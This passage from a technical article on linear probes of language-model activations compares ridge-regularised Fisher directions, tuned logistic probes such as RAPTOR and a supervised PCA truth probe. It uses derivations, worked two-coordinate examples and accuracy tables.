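| λ | Direction | Accuracy | Accuracy with covariance −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
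| 0 | (1, −1) | 97.7% | 81.4% |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 96.3% | 86.6% |
| 10 | (1, −0.09) | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| λ → ∞ | (1, 0) | 92.1% | 92.1% |

When Σ_w is known exactly and new data follow the same distribution, any ridge term lowers accuracy. A ridge term helps when the covariance changes, as in the last column, or when the estimate of Σ_w is poor. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, accuracy rises from about 81% at the piling limit to 88% with λ = 0.1, 94% with λ = 1 and 96% for the mean difference. That example favours a large λ because its true covariance is the same in all directions, which makes δ the correct direction. Real activations have unequal variances and correlated coordinates, so the best λ usually lies between the limits.

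### Choosing λ

The best value of λ cannot be found from the training data. Among all vectors with the same value of wᵀδ, w_λ has the smallest wᵀΣ_w w + λ‖w‖², so raising λ favours shorter vectors even when their within-class variance is larger. The ordinary Fisher criterion on the training data therefore never increases with λ, and choosing λ by that criterion would always give λ = 0.

To choose λ, a researcher needs a validation set separate from the training and test data. The researcher estimates δ and Σ_w on the training set, computes w_λ for a series of λ values, keeps the λ with the highest validation accuracy, and measures that probe once on the test set. One eigendecomposition of Σ_w is enough for the whole series, since only the divisors νⱼ + λ change. With 500 validation statements and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the accuracies for many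 values of λ may be too close to distinguish. Among those values, a larger λ gives a direction closer to δ, and that direction tends to vary less from sample to sample.

The series should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and cover several orders of magnitude, because λ is a variance and its natural size depends on the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies Σ_w by 100, and λ has to grow by the same factor to give the same direction. Activations tend to be larger in later layers and differ in size between models, so λ = 1 might dominate Σ_w in one layer and have no visible effect in another. One remedy is to set

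λ = ρ × trace(Σ_w)/d

where trace(Σ_w)/d is the average within-class variance of a coordinate and ρ has no units. In the two-coordinate example the average is 1.5, so λ = 1 corresponds to ρ = 0.67. A few coordinates with very large variances can dominate the average, so ρ still needs tuning for each layer and model.

Another remedy is to standardise each coordinate to variance one before fitting. A large λ then gives the mean difference of the standardised activations. In the original coordinates, the weight on coordinate j is δⱼ/sⱼ², where sⱼ² is its total variance, so coordinates that vary widely count for less than they do in the plain mean difference.

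### Other ways to handle the covariance

Covariance shrinkage replaces Σ_w with a weighted average of itself and a multiple of the identity:

(1 − α)Σ_w + αmI, where m = trace(Σ_w)/d

Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula that computes α from the training data to minimize the expected squared error in the covariance matrix. Dividing the shrunk covariance matrix by 1 − α gives Σ_w + λI with λ = αm/(1 − α), so shrinkage is equivalent to adding a ridge term, up to a scale factor. In the two-coordinate example, α = 0.4 is equivalent to λ = 1. The formula removes the need for a validation set to choose α, but the α that gives the most accurate covariance matrix may not give the most accurate classifier.

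Regularised discriminant analysis, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 1989, has two tuning parameters. The first blends the separate covariance of each class with the pooled Σ_w, and the second shrinks the result towards a multiple of the identity. Keeping some of the difference between the class covariances gives a curved boundary, which suits classes of unequal spread. *Feature selection in omics prediction problems using cat scores* (2009) cites Friedman for recognising early that discriminant analysis in high dimensions requires regularisation. It describes setting all correlations to zero as a more radical but highly effective option. This leaves a diagonal matrix, which is easy to invert, and the resulting classifier is a form of naive Bayes, also called the independence rule.

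Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, proved that a classifier that ignores correlations can be far better than one that estimates them. They considered two Gaussian classes with a common covariance matrix and compared the two classifiers by their highest error over a set of such problems. In every problem in the set, the optimal separation is at least c and the eigenvalues of the covariance lie between fixed bounds. The class means also satisfy a condition that allows them to be estimated accurately, so the difficulty lies in estimating the covariance.

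Because Σ_w has no inverse when d exceeds n − 2, Bickel and Levina used the pseudo-inverse in the Fisher rule, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and ignores the null space. As d/n goes to infinity, the worst-case error of this rule approaches 1/2, the same as guessing. Their proof uses the case where the true covariance is the identity, so the eigenvectors of Σ_w with non-zero eigenvalues point in random directions and capture a share of δ's squared length that shrinks in proportion to n/d.

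The pseudo-inverse uses only the directions that data piling discards. In the 4,096-coordinate example, where d/n is a moderate 1.35, its accuracy is about 78%, slightly below that of the piling direction. The ridge uses both sets of directions.

For the independence rule, d can be enormous. If (log d)/n goes to zero, its worst-case error approaches

Φ(−c√K₀/(1 + K₀))

where K₀ is the largest condition number that the correlation matrix can have. With K₀ = 1 the coordinates are uncorrelated, and the expression equals the error of the best possible classifier. The two-coordinate example has c = 4 and K₀ = 5.83, which gives an error of 7.9%. That is exactly the error of the independence rule there, because the rule ignores the second coordinate and uses the mean difference. Bickel and Levina estimated K₀ at about 30 for a set of leukaemia data. With c = 4 the worst-case error would be 24%,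 yet on those data the independence rule did much better than the Fisher rule.

The result does not carry over directly to activations, where d/n is often near one and a few directions can hold much of the variance. Bickel and Levina point out that if every pair of coordinates has the same positive correlation, K₀ grows with d and the worst-case error of the independence rule is also 1/2. A component shared by many coordinates of an activation would have a similar effect.

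A third approach applies PCA first and computes the Fisher direction from the top k components. If k is no larger than n − 2, Σ_w usually has an inverse in the reduced space. PCA sets the multiplier on low-variance components to zero, whereas the ridge only lowers it from 1/νⱼ to 1/(νⱼ + λ). This protects against unreliable small eigenvalues, but it also discards any low-variance direction that separates the classes, like the second axis in the first section's example. Like λ, k needs validation.

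### A tuned ridge for logistic probes

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, tested how much tuning matters for probes on language models. RAPTOR is a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, and its intended use is to find directions for steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², applies to the weights of the probe and not to a covariance matrix. If the loss were squared error, the distinction would not matter, because penalising the weights would then give exactly the direction (Σ_w + λI)⁻¹δ. With the logistic loss, the solution satisfies

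λw = (1/n) ∑ᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for one class and 0 for the other, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of the first class. When λ is large, w is small and all the pᵢ are nearly equal, and the right-hand side becomes a multiple of δ. This end of the path matches the Fisher probe. At the other end, if a flat boundary separates the training examples, the direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin, not the piling direction. A support vector machine also finds the widest-margin boundary when it allows no training errors. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, prove that support vector machines are related to both the mean difference and the maximal data piling direction.

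Linear classifiers often separate the training data perfectly. Gao and colleagues fitted linear support vector machines to six datasets at 28 layers each, and 152 of the 168 fits reached zero training error. Some of the fits did not fully converge, so the count is approximate. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution.

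For each layer, Gao and colleagues standardised the last-token activations and tried 100 values of λ, from 10,000/n down to 0.01/n. They kept the λ with the highest validation accuracy, or the largest such λ if several tied, and then refitted the probe on the training and validation sets together. The experiments covered six instruction-tuned models and six datasets, including true and false statements, hate speech and sarcasm.

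The table compares RAPTOR with logistic regression at a fixed λ of 1/n, the mean difference with a threshold halfway between the class means, and two more elaborate methods, GCS and xRFM. GCS models a concept as a distribution over directions, and xRFM is non-linear. To measure stability in three of the six models, Gao and colleagues retrained each probe on 20 random subsets, each containing 80% of the data, and averaged the absolute cosine between the resulting directions.

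| Method | Accuracy at best layer | Accuracy averaged over layers | Median stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, λ = 1/n | 83.6% | 78.3% | 0.81 |
| RAPTOR | 86.6% | 81.9% | 0.90 |
| Mean difference | 82.7% | 74.7% | 0.99 |
| GCS | 84.9% | 78.5% | 0.95 |
| xRFM | 86.4% | 81.9% | 0.70 |

The first three rows broadly follow the ridge path. Stability increases towards the mean difference, while accuracy is highest in between. The comparison is inexact because the mean-difference probe uses unstandardised activations, and its fixed threshold may cause some of its errors. On easy data, the choice of method hardly matters. For statements about cities, every method exceeded 97% accuracy at the best layer of every model. On Common, a harder set of general claims, the mean difference beat the fixed ridge in all six models, so a penalty that is too weak can be worse than ignoring the covariance.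 The stability scores are probably higher than they would be for probes trained on separate data, because any two of the 20 training samples share about 80% of their examples.

Gao and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which activations are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and n and d grow in a fixed ratio. They split the learned weight vector into a part of length α along the true direction and a perpendicular part of length σ. Accuracy depends on α/σ, and two probes trained on independent samples have a cosine similarity of about α²/(α² + σ²). If α is three times σ, this is 0.9. The theory predicts that accuracy can rise and then fall as λ grows, and that at a fixed d it depends on n through n/d.

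They tested the prediction about n/d on real activations in 12 settings, with six sample sizes in each. The median rank correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.86. This is weak support for the theory, because they reported the λ with the highest correlation in each setting, and the prediction used quantities estimated from the probe's own scores.

The advantage of a tuned ridge can also depend on how the researcher splits the data. On CounterFact, a set of factual statements, RAPTOR's lead over xRFM at the best layer was 1.94 percentage points when Gao and colleagues split the statements at random. When they kept all statements about the same subject in one part, the lead fell to 0.01 points because xRFM's accuracy rose by about 3.4 points and RAPTOR's by only about 1.5. If a subject appears in both a true and a false statement, a probe that has learned to associate it with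 one label will misclassify the other statement, which may explain why random splits lowered the scores.

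## The supervised PCA probe, step by step

The Fisher probe multiplies δ by the inverse of Σ_w + λI, which gives less weight to directions with more variation within the classes. The sPCA probe of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead adds Σ_b, Σ_w and λI and keeps the directions along which the sum is largest, so variation within the classes makes a direction more likely to be kept. The probe therefore selects almost the same directions as ordinary PCA, and the labels have almost no influence until the last step, a logistic regression.

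### The steps of the algorithm

Algorithm 4 in the paper's appendix defines the probe. Its inputs are the last-token activations of n statements, their labels, the number of directions k and a ridge strength λ > 0. The training set contains only true and false statements, because the "neither" statements are removed beforehand. The steps are as follows.

1. Divide the activations into true and false ones.
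2. Compute the class means μ₊ and μ₋ and the overall mean μ, and subtract from each activation the mean of its class.
3. Compute the covariance of each class, Σ₊ and Σ₋, and pool them: Σ_w = [(n₊ − 1)Σ₊ + (n₋ − 1)Σ₋] / (n − 2).
4. Compute the between-class covariance: Σ_b = [n₊(μ₊ − μ)(μ₊ − μ)ᵀ + n₋(μ₋ − μ)(μ₋ − μ)ᵀ] / n.
5. Add the two and a ridge term: M = Σ_b + Σ_w + λI. Averaging M with its transpose then removes any asymmetry due to rounding.
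6. Find the k eigenvectors u₁, …, u_k of M with the largest eigenvalues ν₁, …, ν_k.
7. Project each activation onto these eigenvectors and divide by the square roots of the eigenvalues, which gives the coordinates xⱼ = uⱼᵀz / √νⱼ.
8. Fit a logistic regression to the k coordinates, with weights θ₁, …, θ_k and a constant β.

For a new activation z, the score is θ₁x₁ + … + θ_k x_k + β. Substituting the definition of xⱼ turns this into wᵀz + β, where

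w = ∑ⱼ (θⱼ / √νⱼ) uⱼ

The sPCA probe is therefore an ordinary linear probe whose weight vector must lie in the span of k eigenvectors. With k = 10 in a model with 4,096 coordinates, the regression fits 11 numbers instead of 4,097.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad left the probe out of their steering experiments because it "does not yield a direction in the same representation space". That is true of θ, which has only k coordinates, but w has d coordinates, so a researcher could add it to an activation like any other direction. It would take an experiment to find out whether this changes the model's answers.

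Ten activations with two coordinates are enough to follow the steps. Put the true ones at (0, 2), (10, 3), (−10, 3), (10, 1) and (−10, 1). The false ones have the same first coordinates and are 4 lower on the second, at (0, −2), (10, −1), (−10, −1), (10, −3) and (−10, −3). The mean difference is δ = (0, 4). Writing diag(a, b) for the matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the algorithm gives

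Σ_w = diag(100, 1), Σ_b = diag(0, 4), M = diag(100 + λ, 5 + λ)

The eigenvectors of M are the two axes, and the first axis has the larger eigenvalue. With k = 1, the probe keeps only the first coordinate, which takes the values 0, 10, −10, 10 and −10 in both classes. The logistic regression can therefore do no better than give every activation a probability of 0.5. The discarded second coordinate separates the classes perfectly, since it is at least 1 for every true activation and at most −1 for every false one.

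### The values of k and λ, and the versions of the code

Algorithm 4 gives no values for k and λ. Neither does the README in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's code repository, which shows how to train the binary probes, including sPCA (named "spca"), and refers readers to a folder of configuration files for the experiment settings. Anyone replicating the probe has to take both values from the code, and k matters a great deal.

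The README also reproduces an abstract that says the study examines two common probing methods, whereas the current paper compares six, including sPCA. The sPCA comparison therefore appears to be a later addition. The code has also changed between releases. The research archive Zenodo holds version 0.7.1 from November 2025 (*Code for the Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, 2025) and version 0.8.1 from March 2026 (*Code for the Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, 2026), so a replication should state which version it used. The algebra below starts from the printed algorithm and applies to a release of the code only if that release builds the same matrix.

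### Why the sum matrix selects the directions of ordinary PCA

The following result is a derivation from the printed steps, not a claim by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad. If Algorithm 4 divided the scatter matrices S_b and S_w by n, M would be exactly Σ_t + λI. Instead it divides S_b by n and S_w by n − 2. Since

S_w/(n − 2) = S_w/n + (2/n) × S_w/(n − 2)

the sum matrix is

M = Σ_t + (2/n)Σ_w + λI

where Σ_w is the algorithm's version, with n − 2 in the denominator. In the example with ten activations, Σ_t is diag(80, 4.8) and (2/n)Σ_w is diag(20, 0.2), and they add up to diag(100, 5).

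The ridge term does not change the eigenvectors. If v is an eigenvector of a matrix A with eigenvalue ν, then (A + λI)v = (ν + λ)v, so v is also an eigenvector of A + λI. Every eigenvalue rises by the same λ, so their order stays the same and the probe keeps the same k directions whatever the value of λ. In the Fisher probe, λ does change the direction, because the ridge term is inside an inverse.

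The term (2/n)Σ_w is the only other difference from PCA. Rearranging the formula shows what it does:

M = [n/(n − 2)] × [Σ_t − (2/n)Σ_b] + λI

The factor n/(n − 2) scales all the eigenvalues equally and does not change the eigenvectors, so M has the same eigenvectors as Σ_t − (2/n)Σ_b. The total covariance Σ_t does not depend on the labels, so the labels enter only through Σ_b, which is subtracted. The supervised matrix M therefore gives slightly less weight to the difference between the classes than ordinary PCA does.

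This effect is visible in the ten-activation example because n is so small. The five activations (0, 2), (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −3) have mean (0, 0), and so do the other five. If these two groups were the classes, Σ_b would be zero and M would be diag(100, 6) + λI. The correct labels instead give diag(100, 5) + λI, so they lower the eigenvalue of the only axis that separates true from false.

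With a realistic number of examples, the effect is negligible. The City Locations training set has about 3,030 true and false statements, so 2/n is 0.07%. A variance estimated from that many Gaussian examples has a standard error of about 2.6%, nearly 40 times as large. In the two-coordinate example with Σ_w = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and δ = (4, 0), the leading eigenvector of M differs from the first principal component by 0.16 degrees if n is 100 and by 0.005 degrees if n is 3,030. In both cases, the eigenvector is slightly farther from δ than the principal component is.

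The labels can still affect the subspace if the k-th and (k+1)-th eigenvalues are almost equal, because a tiny change in the matrix can then swap the corresponding directions. A new sample of statements could also swap them in ordinary PCA.

For these reasons, a researcher could shuffle all the labels and get nearly the same k directions. Only the logistic regression would change. Evidence of how a model represents truth therefore has to come from how well the classes separate within the subspace, not from the fact that a supervised method produced the directions.

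The two other binary probes in the paper use the labels much more to choose their directions. The mean-difference probe scores activations along Σ_w⁻¹δ, the Fisher direction. TTPD, which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler introduced in 2024, fits a least-squares regression to labels of +1 and −1. With the centred activations as the rows of X and the labels in y, its weights are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Since XᵀX equals nΣ_t and Xᵀy equals (2n₊n₋/n)δ, the weights are proportional to Σ_t⁻¹δ, which is again the Fisher direction. TTPD also adds a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. Neither printed formula has a ridge term, so when d is larger than n an implementation needs a pseudo-inverse or another remedy. The sPCA probe avoids this problem because it never inverts a d × d matrix.

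### An uninformative axis that ranks first

Replacing the ten activations with two large, equally common Gaussian classes, while keeping Σ_w = diag(100, 1) and δ = (0, 4), shows how much accuracy the ranking can lose. The Fisher direction is the second axis, where a separation of 4 gives an accuracy of 97.7%. The sum matrix is still diag(100 + λ, 5 + λ), so with k = 1 the probe keeps the first axis for every λ, and its accuracy is 50%. With k = 2, it keeps both axes. An unpenalised logistic regression trained on enough data then puts all the weight on the second axis and reaches 97.7%.

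If the class means are farther apart, with δ = (0, 24), the between-class variance on the second axis is 24²/4 = 144, and M becomes diag(100 + λ, 145 + λ). The second axis now ranks first, so k = 1 is enough and the probe makes almost no errors.

In general, suppose the class difference lies along an eigenvector of Σ_w, with within-class variance s² and separation D. For equal classes, the total variance in that direction is

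s²(1 + D²/4) = s²(1 + J)

where J is the Fisher criterion. To outrank another direction with total variance V and no class difference, the separation must be greater than 2√(V/s² − 1). With V = 100 and s² = 1, this is 19.9 standard deviations, about five times the separation that gives 97.7% accuracy.

A common way to choose k is to keep enough components to account for some share of the total variance, often 90% or 95%. With δ = (0, 4), the first axis accounts for 100/105, or 95.2%, so either threshold would select k = 1 and leave the probe at chance. Explained variance is calculated without the labels, so it cannot show whether a component helps separate the classes.

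### Where the Fisher direction returns

The eigenvectors of M do not solve the Fisher problem, but dividing by the square roots of the eigenvalues makes part of the solution reappear. Suppose that k = d, so the probe discards nothing, and that the final classifier uses the mean difference in the new coordinates instead of logistic regression. The class means differ by uⱼᵀδ/√νⱼ on coordinate j. Multiplying this by xⱼ = uⱼᵀz/√νⱼ and adding over all coordinates gives the score

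∑ⱼ (uⱼᵀz)(uⱼᵀδ)/νⱼ = zᵀM⁻¹δ

In the original coordinates, the direction is therefore M⁻¹δ. The method divides both the data and the mean difference by the square root of each eigenvalue, and the two divisions together give the full inverse.

This direction is proportional to that of the ridge-regularised Fisher probe. Write c for n₊n₋/n², so that Σ_b = cδδᵀ, and let w_λ = (Σ_w + λI)⁻¹δ. Then

M w_λ = (Σ_w + λI)w_λ + cδ(δᵀw_λ) = (1 + c δᵀw_λ)δ

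Multiplying both sides by M⁻¹ and dividing by the number in brackets gives

M⁻¹δ = w_λ / (1 + c δᵀw_λ)

The two vectors differ only in length. The ridge term had no effect on the eigenvectors, but it is part of the eigenvalues νⱼ that divide the components, so it now has the same role as in the Fisher probe.

The argument also works for smaller k. Let U be the d × k matrix whose columns are the retained eigenvectors. In the subspace they span, the within-class covariance is UᵀΣ_w U and the mean difference is Uᵀδ. Since UᵀMU is the diagonal matrix of the k eigenvalues, the same algebra shows that the mean difference in the whitened coordinates is the ridge-regularised Fisher direction of the projected data. The procedure is therefore PCA (up to the small term in 2/n) followed by Fisher's discriminant.

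Face recognition researchers used this combination long before language models. Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, reduced images with PCA before computing Fisher directions, because there were far fewer images than pixels and Σ_w had no inverse. They kept n − C components, where C is the number of people to recognise, so that the within-class scatter could have an inverse in the reduced space. For two classes and 3,030 statements, this rule would keep 3,028 of the 3,029 components with any variance. A probe with k = 10 discards far more before the discriminant uses the labels.

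The example with Σ_w = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and δ = (4, 0) shows the effects of k, λ and the final classifier. The accuracies are for equally common Gaussian classes with known means and covariances.

| k | λ | Final classifier | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | either | (1, 0.19) | 90.1% |
| 2 | 0 | mean difference | (1, −1) | 97.7% |
| 2 | 1 | mean difference | (1, −0.5) | 96.3% |
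| 2 | any | unpenalised logistic regression | (1, −1) | 97.7% |

With k = 1 there is only one direction, so the final classifier can set a threshold but cannot improve the direction. λ makes no difference in the last row, although it does for the mean difference.

### What whitening and the ridge do to the regression

Algorithm 4 ends with logistic regression, and the effect of dividing each coordinate by √νⱼ depends on whether that regression has a penalty. Without a penalty, the division doesn't change the fitted probabilities, provided a finite, unique solution exists. The regression can produce the same scores with weight θⱼ on the divided coordinate as with weight θⱼ/√νⱼ on the original one, so the lowest possible loss is the same. In this case λ doesn't change the predictions either, because it affects only the eigenvalues νⱼ.

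The algorithm projects the activations without subtracting their mean, which is also harmless here because it shifts each coordinate by a constant that an unpenalised β absorbs. The division does not produce variances of exactly one. A component with variance s before the ridge has variance s/(s + λ) afterwards, apart from the small correction in 2/n. In the Gaussian example with total variances of 100 and 5, λ = 1 gives variances of 0.99 and 0.83, while λ = 100 gives 0.50 and 0.05. The data are therefore whitened only when λ is small compared with the retained variances.

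The stated reason for the ridge is that it keeps every eigenvalue above zero, so the division is always possible. This matters if k exceeds n − 1, the maximum possible rank of Σ_b + Σ_w, or if some retained variances are zero to within rounding error. For a small k, the leading eigenvalues would normally be positive without the ridge.

A penalty on the weights makes both whitening and λ relevant. Suppose the regression adds α(θ₁² + … + θ_k²) to its average loss. In terms of w, the weight vector in activation space, this penalty equals

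α wᵀMw = α wᵀ(Σ_b + Σ_w)w + αλ‖w‖²

The term wᵀ(Σ_b + Σ_w)w closely approximates the variance of the probe's scores, so whitening penalizes weight more heavily on high-variance directions. Without the division in step 7, the penalty would be just α‖w‖². In the example with variances of 100 and 5, the penalty on a unit of weight is 20 times as large on the noisy axis as on the informative one when λ is zero, but only 1.9 times as large when λ = 100. As λ grows further, the penalty approaches an ordinary penalty on ‖w‖² with strength αλ.

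As the penalty becomes very strong, the regression's direction approaches the mean difference in its input coordinates. This is the ridge-regularised Fisher direction within the subspace if the coordinates are whitened, and the projection of δ onto the subspace if they are not. The final classifiers in the table are therefore the two extremes of the same penalised regression, which gives the mean difference under a strong penalty and the ordinary logistic solution under none.

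The last step of Algorithm 4 is "LogisticRegression", with no penalty specified. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the function of that name applies a squared penalty by default, so λ would matter in an implementation that uses the default settings. The penalty is weak when there are thousands of examples, unless the classes are separable.

Scaling also matters when the classes are separable. Unpenalised logistic regression then approaches the boundary with the widest margin, and the width of a margin depends on the units of each coordinate. For example, with one true example at (10, 1) and one false example at (−10, −1), the widest margin corresponds to weights proportional to (10, 1). Dividing the first coordinate by 10 moves the examples to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the widest margin then corresponds to weights proportional to (0.1, 1) on the original coordinates. Both boundaries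 classify the training data perfectly, but they classify a new activation at (−5, 2) differently, because it scores −48 with weights (10, 1) and 1.5 with weights (0.1, 1). City Locations is an easy dataset, so its training data could realistically be separable even after projection to a moderate k.

### How many components to keep

With an unpenalised regression, k is the only setting of the probe that matters. The formula s²(1 + J) shows roughly how large k may have to be. Suppose the within-class variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the class difference lies entirely along the direction in 100th place, with a separation of 4. Then J is 4, and the total variance in that direction is 5/100, the same as for the direction in 20th place. The probe would therefore perform at chance with 10 components but could reach 97.7% accuracy with 25. With a separation of 2, the informative direction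 would rank only about 50th. In real activations, δ is probably spread across many eigenvectors, and accuracy would then rise more gradually with k.

More components also give the regression more weights to estimate. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) derives the best compromise for a related procedure, which computes principal components from unlabelled data, projects a separate labelled dataset onto the top k, and fits a linear regression. In the paper's model, the activations are Gaussian, with higher variance in one direction and equal variance in all others, and the target is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus noise. The labels hardly affect the sPCA probe's subspace, so a researcher could also estimate it from unlabelled statements, which would make the two procedures more similar.

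Their formula for the error in the estimated weights has three parts. The first is missing signal, the share of the true weights that the regression cannot recover because PCA discarded it or because there are too few labelled examples. The second is leaked signal, which arises when a discarded direction is correlated with the retained ones and the regression attributes some of its effect to them. The third is variance, which comes from the noise and from the discarded signal that did not leak. The variance becomes extremely large when k is close to the number of labelled examples, so adding components can make the probe much worse before making it better.

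The table shows the size of these effects in a special case, using the formulas of Njaradi and colleagues for two extreme choices of k. The case assumes unlimited unlabelled data, 4,096 coordinates, 3,030 labelled examples, a true weight vector of length one, and a leading direction with 50 times the variance of any other. The errors are mean squared errors on new data, minus the unavoidable noise.

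| Cosine between true weights and leading direction | Noise variance | Error, leading component only | Error, all components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

When the true weights mostly follow the leading direction and the labels are noisy, keeping one component is better than keeping all of them. With less noise, the regression can estimate the rest of the weights, and discarding the other components adds more error than it removes. When the true weights are at right angles to the leading direction, as in the diag(100, 1) example, the leading component alone predicts nothing. An intermediate k may do better than either extreme.

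Njaradi and colleagues find that the smallest representations work best when unlabelled data are abundant and labelled data are scarce, and that larger ones work better when unlabelled data are limited. A small unlabelled sample gives inaccurate principal components, so keeping more of them reduces the risk of losing the useful direction. The researchers report similar patterns in linear probes on pretrained language models. Their theory is only a guide for the sPCA probe, because the probe classifies instead of predicting a continuous target and uses the same statements to compute the eigenvectors and fit the regression.

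Errors in the estimated components matter at the sizes typical of probing. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates and 3,030 training statements, the within-class variance is 1 in every direction. If the class means are 4 apart, the direction of the class difference has the highest total variance. The estimated first component then has a cosine of about 0.83 with the true δ, and a probe with k = 1 is about 95% accurate, close to the 96% accuracy of a probe that uses the estimated mean difference. PCA is a good way to find a large class difference when the noise has the same variance in every direction.

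It fails abruptly when the difference is smaller. Models of this kind have a threshold, the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, below which the estimated leading component is asymptotically uninformative about the true one. For this ratio of d to n, the threshold is a distance of about 2.16 between the class means. At a distance of 2, the best possible accuracy is 84% and the estimated mean difference achieves about 74%, but in the limit of large d and n the first component of M carries no information about the class. The mean difference does better because it uses the labels to find the direction, while the sum matrix does not benefit from them.

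Two components were enough in Marks and Tegmark's plots of the larger LLaMA-2 models, but the datasets plotted varied little except in truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements vary in subject, and each dataset mixes affirmative and negated sentences, so the leading components may capture differences other than truth. A researcher can choose k on a validation set, as with λ in the Fisher probe, trying 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, up to several hundred or more. If accuracy is still rising at the largest k, the search has stopped too early, and a poor score may result from using too few components rather than from a lack of signal in the activations.

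## Other methods that let labels guide the projection

The labels hardly affect which directions the sPCA probe keeps. Several other methods called "supervised PCA" do use the labels to choose directions, but they maximise different quantities. De Bodt and colleagues even describe linear discriminant analysis, which finds the Fisher direction, as "a supervised version of PCA". Readers therefore have to check a paper's formula to know which method it uses.

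### Changing the weight on within-class variance

Several methods take the leading eigenvectors of

Σ_b + γΣ_w

and differ only in the number γ. With γ = 1 the matrix is the total covariance and the method is PCA, whose directions nearly coincide with those of the sum matrix M. With γ = 0 only Σ_b remains, and for two classes its one eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is the mean difference δ. With γ = −1 the method is the maximum margin criterion, which subtracts within-class variance from between-class variance.

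A short calculation shows how γ changes the first direction for two classes. Write Σ_b = cδδᵀ, and let u be the leading eigenvector and ν its eigenvalue. Then (Σ_b + γΣ_w)u = νu rearranges to (νI − γΣ_w)u = c(δᵀu)δ, so unless u is at right angles to δ,

u ∝ (νI − γΣ_w)⁻¹δ

The inverse divides the part of δ along each eigenvector of Σ_w by ν − γs², where s² is the within-class variance along that eigenvector. If γ is positive, the noisier parts of δ have smaller divisors and gain weight. If γ is negative they lose weight, as in the Fisher probe. For γ = −g, with g and ν both positive, the formula becomes

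u ∝ (Σ_w + (ν/g)I)⁻¹δ

which is the ridge-regularised Fisher direction with λ = ν/g. The table shows the effect in the earlier example with Σ_w = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and δ = (4, 0).

| γ | First direction | Accuracy | Equivalent ridge λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.19) | 90.1% | none |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 92.1% | infinite |
| −1 | (1, −0.30) | 95.0% | 2.30 |
| −4 | (1, −1) | 97.7% | 0 |

The Fisher direction appears at γ = −4 because the largest value of the Fisher criterion, J_max, is 4 in this example. For any data with an invertible Σ_w, the variance difference uᵀ(Σ_b − J_max Σ_w)u is zero along the Fisher direction and negative along every other, so the Fisher direction ranks first. Making γ more negative moves the top direction away from the Fisher direction. In the limit, the top direction is the one with the least within-class variance, and accuracy in the example falls to 95.6%. If Σ_w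 is singular because there are too few examples, the limit is instead the maximal data piling direction, provided δ has a component in the null space of Σ_w.

Li, Jiang and Zhang introduce the maximum margin criterion in *Efficient and Robust Feature Extraction by Maximum Margin Criterion*. They define the margin between two classes as the squared distance between the class means minus the total variance of each class. Averaging over pairs of classes gives trace(Σ_b − Σ_w), and the leading eigenvectors of Σ_b − Σ_w maximise this quantity after projection onto unit vectors. The procedure doesn't require inverting a matrix. Fixing the within-class variance of the projected data, instead of the length of the vectors, gives Fisher's method.

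Li and colleagues offered the criterion as an alternative to adding a constant to the diagonal of Σ_w, partly because researchers had no theory for choosing the constant. For two classes, the formula above shows that their method also adds such a constant, equal to the leading eigenvalue ν. This is convenient, but nothing guarantees that ν is a good value.

The equivalence also requires ν to be positive, which fails when J_max is less than 1. For two classes of equal size, this happens when they are less than 2 standard deviations apart. Suppose one axis has within-class variance 1 and a class separation of 1.5, and another has within-class variance 0.01 and no class difference. The criterion is 0.56 − 1 = −0.44 for the first axis and −0.01 for the second. The second axis therefore scores higher, even though a probe on it would be at chance and a probe on the first would reach 77% accuracy.

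Li and colleagues compared the maximum margin criterion with a method that maximises between-class scatter within the null space of Σ_w, which for two classes would give the maximal data piling direction. They used 400 photographs of 40 people, with three training images per person. The maximum margin criterion generally made fewer errors and ran about four times as fast. The null-space method did much worse when they shrank the images to 168 pixels, which left a small null space. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they did not compare their method with a tuned ridge.

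### Rewarding distance between pairs of examples

PCA has an equivalent definition in terms of pairs: it maximises the sum of squared distances between all pairs of projected points. Mirkes, Stasenko and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adaptation Principal Component Analysis*, describe a supervised version that gives each pair a weight:

H(u) = ½ ∑ᵢ∑ⱼ Wᵢⱼ (uᵀzᵢ − uᵀzⱼ)²

The weight is 1 if the two examples belong to different classes and −α if they belong to the same class. Maximising H pushes the classes apart and pulls each class together. *Gaussian-Mixture-Model-based Cluster Analysis Finds Five Kinds of Gamma Ray Bursts* (2017) traces the approach to Koren and Carmel (2004). Their weights are never negative, so their version can ignore distances within a class but cannot penalise them.

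The pairwise method belongs to the γ family. Two examples from different classes differ partly because the class means differ and partly because of variation within the classes, so rewarding their distance rewards noise too. For classes of equal size, collecting terms gives a matrix proportional to

Σ_b + ½(1 − α)Σ_w

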